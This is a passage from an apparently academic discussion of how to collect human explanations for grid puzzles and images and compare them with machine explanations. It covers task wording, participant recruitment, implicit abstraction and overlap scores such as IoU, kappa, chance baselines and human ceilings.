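The most helpful maps came from people's first impression, after a program removed isolated fixations as noise. This suggests that gaze provides information about subtle cues that is lost when people have to point them out. I would not rely on this result too heavily, though.

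The gain came mainly from printouts and artificial eyes. For printed pictures of contact lenses, every kind of gaze map made the network worse. The gaze maps and the hand-drawn marks also came from two earlier studies with different participants, so some of the difference may be due to who took part.

### Looking to decide and looking to explain

Maps of where people look change with their task, even when an eye tracker is used for both tasks. In *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 62 people looking at 160 images in 20 categories, such as lions, harps and pizzas. They first named each image aloud as soon as they recognised it. Later they saw the images again with the correct labels and typed an explanation of why each label fitted, imagining a reader who did not know the category, such as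 a very young child.

Participants looked more widely when explaining than when naming. Naming takes only enough evidence to decide, and participants did it in about a second, whereas an explanation is supposed to cover whatever is relevant. The instructions also encouraged participants to look for parts to list, since they called for sufficient information and included a model explanation of an elephant that listed its trunk, tusk and ear. How widely people looked in one task did not predict how widely they looked in the other, so wide-ranging gaze was not simply a personal habit.

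The team compared these maps with those produced by two attribution methods, Grad-CAM and RISE, for another image-classifying network, ResNet-50. RISE covers random parts of the image and measures how the network's confidence in the category changes. Both methods' maps were more like the gaze of people explaining than the gaze of people naming, and most like that of the participants who explored widely while explaining. RISE's maps came closer than Grad-CAM's.

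Qi and colleagues conclude that attribution maps highlight everything relevant to the network's decision, much as people do when they explain. But the maps may resemble people's simply because both are broad. The team's own control gives this some support, because a plain outline of the object matched the explorers' gaze better than Grad-CAM did and about as well as standard RISE. Only a version of RISE corrected for uneven covering did better than the outline.

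Researchers therefore have to choose a human task that suits their question. To learn whether a machine decides on the same evidence as people, they should record where people look while deciding. Gaze during explanation is the better comparison if they want to know whether the machine explains as people do.

### Wording the instruction

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much the wording of the instructions matters when crowd workers mark the important words in a text. They used 100 film reviews and 100 common-sense questions, with three workers per text. Under the vaguer instructions, workers marked words that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Under a more precise version, they marked a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer.

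Workers marked between 29 and 38 per cent of the words in a review with the vague wordings, but only 21 per cent with the precise one, which also made them agree with one another most. The precise wording did not improve agreement on the common-sense questions. Showing workers examples of good marks made their own marks longer or shorter, depending on the examples, but did not increase agreement.

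The wording also affected how the machine explanations scored. Integrated Gradients, a method for estimating each word's influence on a model, had agreement scores with the human marks ranging from 0.34 to 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for a simpler method, Gradient, ranged from 0.39 to 0.42. Integrated Gradients scored higher than Gradient with the removal instruction but lower with most of the others. A researcher's choice of instruction could therefore determine which method scores better, perhaps without the researcher noticing.

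The exact wording of the instruction also affects which details participants mark. Asking what would change if a detail were removed identifies necessary details. This would work well in the invented grid, where removing one sealing obstacle is enough to change the answer. But if a second wall stood behind the first, removing any single obstacle would change nothing, and a participant who followed the instruction literally would mark nothing. Researchers who want a sufficient set of details should ask for one, as Das and colleagues did when they told participants to uncover just enough for someone else to answer.

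Researchers must also decide whether to tell participants which answer to explain. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, let people choose their own answer first, because people are unreliable at explaining other people's choices. But to compare reasons for the same answer, the team had to set aside every text on which its groups of participants disagreed, which left 522 of 1,243. Puzzles with a provable result avoid this problem, since everyone can accept that the grid is unsolvable before explaining why.

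### Whom to recruit

The same study shows that the details people select vary with their background. Jakobsen and colleagues recruited participants in six groups, defined by two age bands (35 and under, 38 and over) and three of the recruitment platform's ethnic categories (Black, Latino and White). After exclusions, 744 people remained. Each completed about ten items, which involved judging whether a review was positive or negative or answering a common-sense question, and marked the words that supported each answer.

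The six groups marked different words even when they all gave the same answer. Older White participants tended to agree most with the other groups on which words to mark. Young Black participants agreed least with the others on the reviews, though not on the common-sense questions.

The team then identified the words that most influenced 16 language models, all small by today's standards. On the reviews, these words generally overlapped more with the words marked by older participants than with those marked by younger ones. The exception was young White participants on one set of film reviews. The overlap score averaged only 0.29, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. On the common-sense questions, the groups hardly differed. A model's accuracy for a group did not predict how well the words that influenced it matched the words that group marked.

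A study should therefore describe its participants and recruit the people whose reasons are supposed to be the standard. That means lawyers for court judgments, and a sample of the public for a tool that the public will use.

Crowd workers may also not do the task at all. Chiang and Lee first recruited workers whose earlier clients had approved more than 80 per cent of their work. On the common-sense questions, about 17 per cent of submissions had no words marked, although the instructions said that the researchers would reject these. Raising the approval threshold to 95 per cent cut the figure to 1.7 per cent, but some workers still marked only the first word or scattered words like "the" and "is". Using the platform's own certificate of quality did not solve this. The researchers eventually set ten trial tasks and hand-picked the workers who took a reasonable time and marked words sensibly.

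*ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024) describes a similar experience with workers who rated written explanations. They had approval rates of at least 98 per cent and at least 5,000 approved tasks, yet their agreement was 0.139 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team hired and trained research assistants instead.

If researchers keep only the workers whose marks look right to them, the selection itself will make the remaining participants agree with one another and with the researchers. Chiang and Lee tried to avoid this by not requiring any particular pattern of marks. It is safer to exclude people for empty answers, impossibly fast responses or failed attention checks than for marking an unexpected place.

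### How many people and how many items

The number of participants depends on the difference the study hopes to detect. For comparing two groups, a common rule of thumb is

n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the expected difference in standard deviations. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Qi and colleagues expected a large difference between people with different viewing habits, with d = 0.8, and calculated that they needed 52 participants in all. The rule gives 25 per group, which is nearly the same. For a medium difference of 0.5, it gives 64 per group, or 128 people.

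Adding participants does not reduce uncertainty that comes from the items. Müller and colleagues pooled their participants into one map per image and task because many people made only one or two fixations, too few for individual maps. Their statistics therefore treat the 60 images as the sample. These images covered only six categories, which did not all give the expected results. Dining rooms gave results like those for objects, because people concentrated on the table, while offices gave results like those for landscapes. With only two categories of each type, it's hard to tell whether a finding is about indoor scenes in general or just about dining tables.

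Several people should explain each item, so that the machine's agreement with people can be compared with people's agreement with each other. Das and colleagues collected three maps for each image they used for testing. Jakobsen and colleagues had six people mark each text, one from each of six groups. Their design can show that groups differ on average over hundreds of texts, but not whether two people differ on a particular text because of their backgrounds or only because individuals vary. A study of group differences on particular puzzles would need several members of each group on every puzzle.

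### Trying the task out first

A pilot is the simplest way to find out whether participants understand the question as the researchers do. At TU Wien, a handful of people would have been enough to reveal the two readings of "the reason". Such differences are easy to spot when pilot participants are asked to explain in their own words what they marked and why.

*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023) describes a procedure that other online studies could copy. The team tested the task among themselves, then on the platform's practice site and in small paid batches, revising it after comments from the workers. Workers had to pass qualification questions about the parts of the instructions that were easy to get wrong. The researchers also removed anyone who finished in under five seconds.

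The pilot needs a criterion for success other than resemblance to the machine's explanation. Das and colleagues used a good one, which was whether a second group could answer from what the first had uncovered. For a grid puzzle, the equivalent would be to show the marked cells to someone new and ask them why the puzzle has no solution. Researchers can use this test to settle the instruction, the exclusion rules and how to sort the answers before they look at any of the machine's explanations.

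## Details people use but do not mark

In the invented grid, Person A marked all four obstacles that seal the corner. This is the fullest of the three human answers, but it depends on two unmarked facts that Person A must have taken for granted. The obstacles keep the agent out of the corner only if it starts outside, and keeping it out makes the puzzle unsolvable only if the corner contains a free cell. The table shows what happens when these or other unmarked details change but the four marked obstacles stay the same.

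| Change | Can the agent reach the corner? | Is the puzzle solvable? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts at (8,1) | Yes, but not the 54 free cells outside it | No |
| Obstacles fill the corner | There are no free cells there to reach | Yes |
| The agent may also move diagonally | Yes, by stepping from (6,3) to (7,2) | Yes |
| The obstacle at (2,5) disappears | No | No |

Person A's explanation no longer works after any of the first three changes, even though the marked cells stay the same. It still works after the last change.

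This kind of omission is called implicit abstraction. A person simplifies a problem without saying so and leaves unmarked some facts that the explanation depends on. This can mislead any study that compares marks, because people may mark less than they use. mDASPAR can't leave things out in the same way, because it has to single out anything whose exact position matters to its proof. A comparison of marks would therefore count the cells next to a Visitall dead end as a disagreement, even though the participants and the program both relied on the dead end having only one way in. Eiter and colleagues concluded that people draw on background knowledge and need not state how objects are related, and that giving machines the same ability is still a challenge.

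### Four ways a mark departs from the full reason

People leave out background facts, such as where the agent starts and how it may move. They are probably following what the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The researcher who hands out the grid can see the starting cell, so a participant has no reason to point it out. In their 2026 study of simplified explanations, Saribatur and colleagues appeal to the same maxim to argue that an explanation should separate the essential steps from distracting details.

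If people leave details out because of Grice's maxim, they should leave out less when their audience knows less. The image studies give this some support. In Qi and colleagues' study, participants looked at more of a picture when explaining it to an imagined young child than when naming it, although the instructions also encouraged them to list parts. This prediction would be easy to test with grids by asking some participants to explain the puzzle to someone who can see it and others to explain it over the telephone.

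Marks also leave out relations between objects, partly because no cell represents a relation. Person A's four obstacles enclose the corner only together with the left and bottom edges of the grid, and only if they leave no gap. Whether (6,2) and (7,3) leave a gap depends on whether diagonal moves are allowed. Colouring the four cells doesn't show that they form a barrier. Better instructions won't solve this unless participants can also draw lines or write a sentence.

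Person B marked the unreachable cells, which are a consequence, instead of the cause. Here too, the person may have expected the audience to see the obstacles around those cells. The wording of the task may also have influenced the choice, since an area that "shows the reason" could mean the place where the problem is visible.

The line between cause and consequence is less clear in Visitall. Most participants marked the dead-end cells, which are a consequence of the obstacles but a cause of the failure. Saribatur and colleagues call the surrounding obstacles the actual cause, but participants who marked the cells also identified a cause, one step later in the causal chain.

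Person C marked a repair, an obstacle whose removal would solve the puzzle. This fits a finding reported in Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that explanations are usually contrastive. People who ask why something happened generally want to know why it happened instead of something else, but they often don't state the alternative. Person C may have compared the grid with the most similar solvable grid, which has one obstacle fewer. Person A may have compared it with a grid that has no barrier. Both correctly answered "why is this unsolvable?", but for different unstated alternatives.

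### Whether people know what they relied on

Grice's maxim and contrastive explanation both assume that people know more than they mark. But people may also leave out a detail because they don't know they relied on it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed social psychology experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their own higher-order reasoning. They argued that people explain their actions by consulting an everyday theory about what would plausibly cause such behaviour. These explanations are sometimes right, but only because the theory happens to be right.

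*Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on the costs and benefits of such invented reasons, describes the best-known example. In a supposed consumer survey, participants chose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They strongly preferred the pair furthest to the right but did not mention position when the researchers asked for their reasons.

If this holds for the grids, participants would mark obstacles because they believe that obstacles block paths, whether or not they found the answer by looking at them. The marks would then show their theory of the puzzle instead of their reasoning. But Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report an influence accurately when it was conspicuous and a plausible cause, as the obstacles in a small grid are.

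Photographs are more of a problem. Nisbett and Wilson considered it absurd to ask people how much they relied on converging parallel lines when judging depth, because hardly any of this processing is conscious. Asking people which parts of a picture made them recognise a desert is a similar question.

Later authors have narrowed the claim. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that many sceptics overlook a distinction in the 1977 article. Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's reports of why they do things, but accepted that people know what they are attending to at a given moment. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. On this view, the shoppers' failure to notice the influence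 of position doesn't show that they were wrong about how they deliberated. Similarly, a participant may not know why one corner of a grid caught their eye but still know how they worked out that it was sealed.

More recently, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as size or kitchen quality for the homes. Afterwards, participants rated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best accounted for the actual choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many people had used just one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 when these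 people were excluded.

People could give accurate ratings by watching their own choices and drawing conclusions from them. To check this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurately judging how the person had chosen. The people who made the choices were more accurate than the observers, which suggests they had some information that their choices did not reveal.

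Participants were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had considered all of them or used a shortcut, than at reporting the weight they gave each one. The standardised coefficient linking reports to behaviour was between 0.22 and 0.27 for the shortcuts and between 0.52 and 0.74 for the weights. Some of this gap may exist because shortcuts are hard to identify from people's choices. If the gap is real, people find it easier to say which details mattered than how the details worked together, and an explanation of a grid puzzle needs both.

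Choosing a home is not much like solving a puzzle, so the figures do not apply to puzzles. Morris and colleagues also asked about every attribute in turn, so participants couldn't leave one out by not thinking of it. In a marking task, participants decide what to mention, so some details are probably missing from their marks because nobody asked about them.

### What people keep in mind in a maze

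In a 2022 *Nature* article on planning, Ho and colleagues also asked about each detail separately. After steering the dot through a maze, participants saw the maze again with one obstacle highlighted and answered "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" on an eight-point scale. They did this for all seven obstacles, and the researchers rescaled the answers to between 0 and 1.

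The model behind the study, value-guided construal, scores each mental picture of the maze as

V(c) = U(plan made with c) − |c|,

where c is the set of obstacles in the picture, |c| is their number and U is the result of following the plan in the real maze, at a cost of 1 per step. An obstacle is therefore worth keeping in mind if overlooking it would cost more than one step. With seven obstacles there are 2⁷ = 128 possible pictures. Ho and colleagues calculated the value of all of them and assumed that people are much more likely to form a picture with a high value. The model's prediction for an obstacle is the total probability of the pictures that contain it.

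The researchers split the 84 obstacles in the twelve mazes at 0.5 twice, first by predicted probability and then by average awareness. The two splits agreed far more often than chance would predict (χ² = 23.03, p = 0.0000016). A one-standard-deviation increase in predicted probability was associated with a 0.133 increase in awareness on the 0-to-1 scale. In a further experiment, 162 people had to plan the whole route in advance because the obstacles disappeared once a participant started to move. The corresponding increase was 0.115.

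Reported awareness is self-report, so the team also tested memory. They designed four new mazes with obstacles that were important for choosing a route but far from the best route. After each maze, 78 participants saw two possible positions for an obstacle and chose the real one. They were better at remembering obstacles the model kept than those it dropped. In another version, obstacles were hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them, and the model also predicted which ones people would uncover.

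Two control groups showed how much of this came from planning. One group looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task. The other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. After the researchers controlled for both groups' responses, the model's coefficient for remembering the right position fell only from 0.648 to 0.58, while its coefficient for reported awareness fell from 0.175 to 0.054. So people's reported awareness of an obstacle seems to come largely from having seen or passed it, and memory is the better sign that they used it to plan.

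### Later work on the same task

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that comparing 128 mental pictures before setting off would defeat the purpose of simplifying, because finding the best simplification takes more effort than planning with every obstacle. Ho and colleagues did not claim that people do this. In Chen and colleagues' model, a person starts with an almost empty picture, imagines moving along a route, and adds an obstacle only when the imagined route runs into it. Obstacles that have not mattered for a while fade from memory.

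Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data and found that this model was better than value-guided construal at predicting which hidden obstacles people uncovered. Its correlations with people's behaviour were 0.88 and 0.95 in the two experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. The two models predicted remembered positions about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93.

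The team then designed a task for which the models make different predictions. Participants saw a ball above a set of obstacles, predicted which of five bins it would fall into, and later had to remember where the obstacles had been. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles that made no difference to the bin it landed in. Others made a large difference, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. Participants remembered the first group better, although value-guided construal predicts that people will ignore those obstacles and remember the others. The correlation with participants' memory was 0.84 for the new model and −0.65 for value-guided construal.

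This result complicates the idea of a detail that someone "used". People think about some details that turn out not to affect the outcome, and the explanation loses nothing it needs if they leave these unmarked. Person A might have traced a path around the harmless obstacle at (2,5) before noticing the sealed corner. Omitting that obstacle makes the mark a less complete record of Person A's thinking but a better explanation. Omitting the starting cell leaves both the record and the explanation less complete. Only the second omission is implicit abstraction in the sense that threatens these studies, so researchers can't measure the problem just by counting everything a participant noticed.

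An object's position also affects whether people notice it. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of the maze experiments and ran a new one with 35 people in a laboratory. Participants who were more aware of an obstacle's two nearest neighbours were also more aware of the obstacle itself, whether or not it mattered for the route. The researchers describe this as attention spilling over, like a spotlight too wide for its target. They changed the value-guided model by averaging each obstacle's score with the mean score of its neighbours within three squares, and the new version fitted people's reports better in all three datasets.

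Awareness also came closer to the original model's predictions when the important obstacles were all on the left or all on the right of the maze. Some participants tended to concentrate on one side even when the important obstacles were on both. This habit was stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between how one-sided participants were in the two types of maze.

The invented grid is an easy case because its four sealing obstacles are close together and far from the other two. A Visitall grid with two dead ends on opposite sides would be harder. When a few TU Wien participants marked only one of two dead ends, Saribatur and colleagues interpreted this as a repair. But these participants may have noticed only one dead end, which would have produced the same marks.

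In the same study, the obstacles that one group of participants reported being aware of were mostly the ones that other groups remembered (a correlation of 0.86) or uncovered with the mouse (0.76). This suggests that you can find roughly the right obstacles by asking people directly and averaging over many of them, even if part of the awareness they report comes from merely seeing the obstacles.

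These participants planned routes or predicted where a ball would land, but they did not have to explain anything. A study of implicit abstraction could ask people to mark the reason for a result and then test their memory for details they did not mark.

### Finding the unmarked details

The simplest way to find these details is to ask each participant, after they finish marking, "What else has to be true for this to be the reason?" Person A would probably mention the starting cell, but could also add that obstacles don't move and that the agent can't leave the grid. Because the list has no natural end, it is sensible to record only facts that vary between the puzzles in the study. Researchers can also vary facts on purpose to make them more noticeable. If the agent always starts in the same corner, participants have little reason to mention it, but if it starts somewhere different each time,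 they have to look for it and may well mark it.

A follow-up question may also lead people to work out a better explanation than the one they started with. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a paper on whether people can learn to introspect, raises the same problem about training. More accurate reports after training do not prove that people have better access to their own thinking, because they may only have learned to guess better. Researchers should therefore keep the first mark separate from the answers to later questions.

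A second procedure is to alter an unmarked detail and ask again. The researcher shows Person A the grid with the corner filled in and asks whether the four marked obstacles still make the puzzle unsolvable. If Person A says no, the explanation depended on the corner being free. Some changes should be harmless, like removing the obstacle at (2,5), so that participants don't learn to answer no every time. This procedure doesn't require people to put their assumptions into words, but they may solve the altered puzzle from scratch. Their answer then shows that they can take the detail into account, but not whether they did so the first time.

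The memory test of Ho and colleagues can help detect unmarked details that people use. After the participant marks the grid, the researcher covers it, shows two possible starting cells, and asks which was the real one. A participant who can't tell is unlikely to have relied on the starting cell's exact position. A correct answer is weaker evidence that the participant did rely on it, because people also remember things that were only close to something important. That evidence is stronger if the participant does worse on other unmarked details that were equally close.

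Causes and repairs need separate questions. A researcher can ask participants to mark in one colour what prevents a solution, and in another what they would change. Person C could then mark all four sealing obstacles as the cause and (6,1) as the repair. Someone who had noticed only one of two dead ends would mark that one in both colours, while someone who had meant it as a repair would also mark the second as a cause. It would also be useful to ask where the problem shows up, so that people like Person B can give that answer.

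Finally, a second person can try to reconstruct the reason. The pilot test, in which someone new sees the marked cells and explains why the puzzle has no solution, is one version of this. To find implicit abstraction, the researcher should show the second person only Person A's four obstacles on an otherwise empty grid. The second person would then have to state assumptions such as "the agent must start outside this corner, and there must be a free cell inside". These show what Person A left out, and Person A can confirm or correct them. If the second person sees the full grid, they will fill in the gaps without noticing, just as Person A did.

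Borrowing the idea of observers from the study by Morris and colleagues, researchers could also show a second person the unsolvable grid and ask them to predict what Person A marked. If strangers predict the marks as accurately as participants repeat their own a week later, the marks probably reflect a shared idea of what a good explanation looks like and are weak evidence of how any one participant found the answer.

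Researchers may also be able to infer what people left out by observing how they act, without asking them. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) takes this approach to planning. It builds on the work of Ho and colleagues but reverses the reasoning, going from a person's behaviour to the details they probably ignored. For example, someone who walks straight across a patch of ice may have ignored the ice when planning their route. This works when people have to act on the problem, but a participant who looks at a grid and colours in a few cells provides much less behaviour to work from.

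### Open or precise instructions

These procedures all add something to an open question. The alternative is to make the question more precise. Eiter and colleagues suggested the wording "mark only the obstacles that cause to have unreachable cells". The 2021 article repeats this suggestion on the grounds that the results would vary less, but it omits the earlier warning that such a study would no longer examine what people mean by an explanation.

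A precise instruction reduces variety partly by giving away some of the answer. In the invented grid, it limits participants to six obstacles instead of 64 cells. Suppose someone who doesn't know why the corner is sealed marks four obstacles at random. Their average overlap with Person A, measured as the number of cells both marked divided by the number marked by either person, would be 0.52. It would be 0.04 if they chose four cells at random from the whole grid. Participants would therefore agree more with one another, and with any program that favours obstacles, even if they understood nothing about the puzzle.

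The wording also builds in the researchers' view of what counts as a cause. In Visitall, an instruction to mark only obstacles would have produced tidier results, but it would have excluded the dead-end cells, which most participants marked when they were free to decide.

However, the open-ended question makes disagreement hard to interpret. Person B's mark shares no cells with Person A's, but the marks alone don't show whether the two saw different reasons or understood the task differently. Low overlap with a program is just as ambiguous. To find out whether people and a program rely on the same obstacles, the researchers need to ask both for the same thing.

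Most studies can ask both questions if the open one comes first. Participants can still follow a precise instruction after answering the open question, but they can't forget "mark only the obstacles" once they have read it. Some may stick to their first answer to appear consistent, so a larger study could also give the precise instruction alone to a separate group. The TU Wien study had only ten participants, too few to divide, but each could have marked every grid twice.

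Researchers should report the marks people make for the precise question and for the open question separately, because they support different claims. The marks for the precise question are the better comparison for mDASPAR, which searches for details that prove a grid unsolvable and does not model repairs. But a claim that its explanations are human-like has to rest on the marks for the open question. If most people answer the open question with a repair, a program that marks only causes does not explain as they do, even if it closely matches their answers to the precise question.

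## Scoring the overlap between two explanations

The TU Wien team judged by eye whether two marks were alike. An overlap score turns that judgement into a number that other people can check. The number depends on the formula, the size of the marks and the units counted, and changing any of these can change the result from disagreement to agreement.

### The main scores

The usual score for marked areas is intersection over union (IoU), the number of cells in both marks divided by the number in either:

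IoU = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Identical marks have an IoU of 1, and marks with nothing in common have an IoU of 0. Cells that neither explainer marked do not count, so leaving the same area blank does not raise the score. The Dice score, which Müller and colleagues used, is 2|A ∩ B| ÷ (|A| + |B|), or 2·IoU ÷ (1 + IoU). It ranks pairs of marks in the same order as IoU but gives higher numbers when the overlap is partial. An IoU of 0.5 is a Dice score of 0.67, so readers have to convert one to the other before comparing studies that use different scores.

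A difference in size between two marks limits both scores. IoU can't exceed the size of the smaller mark divided by the size of the larger. In the invented grid, Person A marked four cells and the machine marked eight, so their IoU can't exceed 0.5. Person C marked one cell, so the highest possible IoU with the machine is 0.125.

Precision and recall help distinguish a difference in size from a difference in location. Precision is the share of the machine's cells that the person also marked, and recall is the share of the person's cells that the machine also marked. The same measures can be used to compare two people. In *Localization of Candidate Kikuchi Regions in RHEED Images* (2026), a study of faint features in electron-diffraction images, two observers had an IoU of only 0.40, but 85 per cent of the pixels in one observer's mark lay inside the other's, which was about twice as large.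 They were marking the same features at different widths. Recall means little on its own, because a machine that marks the whole grid has a recall of 1 with everybody.

Graded maps, which give every part a weight, need a different kind of score. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two explanations put the same n parts. If d is the difference between a part's two ranks, and there are no ties,

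ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)).

The result is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. A swap at the bottom of the list lowers the result as much as a swap at the top, which can be misleading. Suppose one explainer ranks the six obstacles in the invented grid with the four sealing ones first. A second explainer swaps the first with the second and the third with the fourth. A third explainer swaps only the fourth with the fifth, which puts a harmless obstacle above a sealing one. The correlation with the first explainer is 0.89 for the second and 0.94 for the third, although only the third has made a mistake. A top-k score, the share of the k highest-ranked parts that two explanations have in common, avoids this problem here. With k = 4, the second explainer scores 1 and the third 0.75.

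Graded and cut-down maps can give very different scores for the same data. In the study by Müller and colleagues, the landscape drawings hardly overlapped with the network's map (0.06), but their Pearson correlation with it was 0.55 when the team used the full maps. The team concluded that the overlap score measures where attention is greatest, while the correlation measures how it is spread over the whole picture.

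A chance-corrected coefficient subtracts the agreement that two explainers would reach by marking at random. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cells on which the two agree, counting cells that both left blank, and pₑ is the share expected if each scattered the same number of marks at random. Person A and the machine agree on 60 of the 64 cells, or 0.94, which sounds impressive until one works out that chance alone gives 0.83. Kappa is 0.64.

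| Compared with the machine | IoU | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Person B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Person C | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.20 |

Kappa depends on how many blank cells surround the marks. Person A's kappa would fall to 0.50 if the grid were only the bottom-left quarter, and rise to 0.66 if the same marks were in a 16×16 grid. As the number of blank cells grows, kappa approaches the Dice score.

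None of these formulas accounts for distance. Person B's cells are right beside the machine's, but they score no better than four cells in the opposite corner would.

### Cut-offs and pass marks

To compare a graded map with a mark, researchers must decide how much of the map to keep. Keeping more raises the score even when the two are unrelated. If two large maps each cover a share q of the image, placed at random, their IoU is about q ÷ (2 − q). That is 0.03 when each covers 5 per cent and 0.33 when each covers half.

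Some studies also set a threshold and count two marks as agreeing if their IoU exceeds it. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding rip currents in images of the sea, shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Two experts each re-marked 200 frames that the other had marked, without seeing the earlier labels. They agreed on 95 to 98 per cent of the currents at a threshold of 0.5, but on only 52 to 68 per cent at 0.75. A current has no sharp edge, so the result at 0.75 mostly reflects where each expert chose to stop drawing. Publishing the average IoU, or the whole distribution, avoids this dependence on the threshold.

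### The size of the units

In the invented grid, Person A scores 0.5 against the machine when the unit is a single cell. Researchers could argue for a coarser unit, since the imaginary program refines the grid in squares and can't single out an obstacle without its neighbours. The table gives the IoU for blocks of cells, counting a block as marked if any of its cells is marked.

| Compared with the machine | Single cells | 2×2 blocks | 2×2 blocks, shifted by one cell | Quarters of the grid |
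|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Person B | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Person C | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1 |

Person A and the machine agree perfectly when overlap is scored in 2×2 blocks. When it is scored in quarters of the grid, everyone agrees perfectly, because all the marks are in the bottom-left quarter. The same marks can therefore put Person B in total disagreement or total agreement with the machine, depending on the size of the regions compared.

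The third column is more worrying because its blocks are the same size as those in the second, only shifted one row down and one column right, with partial blocks along the edges. This shift alone halves Person A's score and brings Person B almost level. The original blocks suited the machine because they were the squares it had cut.

A researcher who chooses the resolution after seeing the marks can therefore reach almost any conclusion. The smallest unit that both the human and the machine can mark is a sensible default. A study that has reasons to use a coarser unit should choose it before seeing the marks and also publish the fine-grained scores.

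### What chance would give

Suppose a fourth person understands nothing and marks four cells of the invented grid at random. On average, 4 × 8 ÷ 64 = 0.5 of these cells will be among the machine's eight, and the average IoU is 0.05. If this person knows only that obstacles block paths, and marks four of the six obstacles at random, the overlap is larger. The machine marked four of the six obstacles, so the two marks share 4 × 4 ÷ 6 = 2.67 cells on average, and the average IoU is 0.29.

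The first guesser would match Person A's score of 0.5 about once in 9,000 tries and the second once in 15, so the score looks much more remarkable when compared with the first.

The fair baseline is the score someone could get without having found the reason. If the instructions tell participants to mark obstacles, a baseline that scatters marks over free cells is far too easy to beat. Even without that instruction, most people know what obstacles do before they look at a particular grid, so I would report the obstacle baseline in either case. The program's baseline should be the same program choosing its cuts at random. The imaginary machine splits one quarter of the grid and then two of the four squares inside it. It can do this in only 4 × 6 = 24 ways, so a random version would produce exactly the same mark once in 24 tries on average.

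For photographs, the equivalent of knowing about obstacles is knowing that people look at the middle. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) argues that a centre-biased map is the right baseline for anyone interested in what the image itself contributes, and that a uniform map is not. The article rescales every score so that the baseline is 0 and the human gold standard is 1:

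rescaled score = (machine − baseline) ÷ (human − baseline).

In the 2016 study by Das and colleagues, the choice of baseline changes the sign of the result. With a baseline of zero, the best network map (0.26) is 42 per cent of the way to human agreement (0.62). With the central blob (0.46) as the baseline, the same map's rescaled score is −1.25.

### Estimating the human ceiling

To find the human ceiling, researchers have several people do the same task on the same items, then score every pair of people with the formula they use for the machine. In the invented grid, the three pairs have IoUs of 0 (A and B), 0.25 (A and C) and 0 (B and C), an average of 0.08. The machine's average with the three people is 0.21, so it agrees with them more than they agree with one another and passes the ceiling. This can happen because a mark that covers what several people chose will often overlap with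 each person's mark more than those marks overlap with one another. But if the three people read the question in three different ways, the ceiling is so low that passing it means very little.

A low ceiling also limits what any machine could achieve. For any marks A, B and M,

IoU(M, A) + IoU(M, B) ≤ 1 + IoU(A, B).

Person A and Person B share no cells, so no mark could average more than 0.5 against the two of them.

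The ceiling varies with the kind of item. In *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset for studying how children collaborate, two annotators drew boxes around faces and hands. Their average IoU was 0.89 for the child's face and 0.66 for the child's left hand. A program that scored 0.66 on both would match the annotators on the left hand but fall well short of them on the face, and a single average ceiling would hide this difference. Reachability and Visitall grids need separate ceilings for the same reason.

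Human and machine scores also have to come from the same formula. *ABACUS* (2026) tests a program that counts the objects in edited images. Two human annotators gave the same count for 92 per cent of the images, and their chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa) was 0.88. The program agreed with the human reference on 82 per cent. The gap in raw agreement is therefore 0.10, but comparing the program's raw figure with the corrected human one would give 0.06.

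Pooling causes a similar mismatch. A map that combines 25 people's responses is smoother than one person's because individual quirks average out, so two pooled maps will usually agree better than two individual maps. If the machine is scored against a pooled map, the ceiling should be calculated from a pooled map too. One way is to split the participants into two halves at random, pool each half and compare the results. Another is the single-observer baseline in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), which uses one person's gaze to predict where all the others looked. The machine's map can then replace that person's gaze in the same comparison.

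In the study by Müller and colleagues, the average overlap was 0.45 between human maps and 0.27 between human maps and the network's. The 0.45 isn't quite a ceiling for the network's score, because it comes from comparing the same 25 people across different tasks and doesn't show how far one person agrees with another on the same task.

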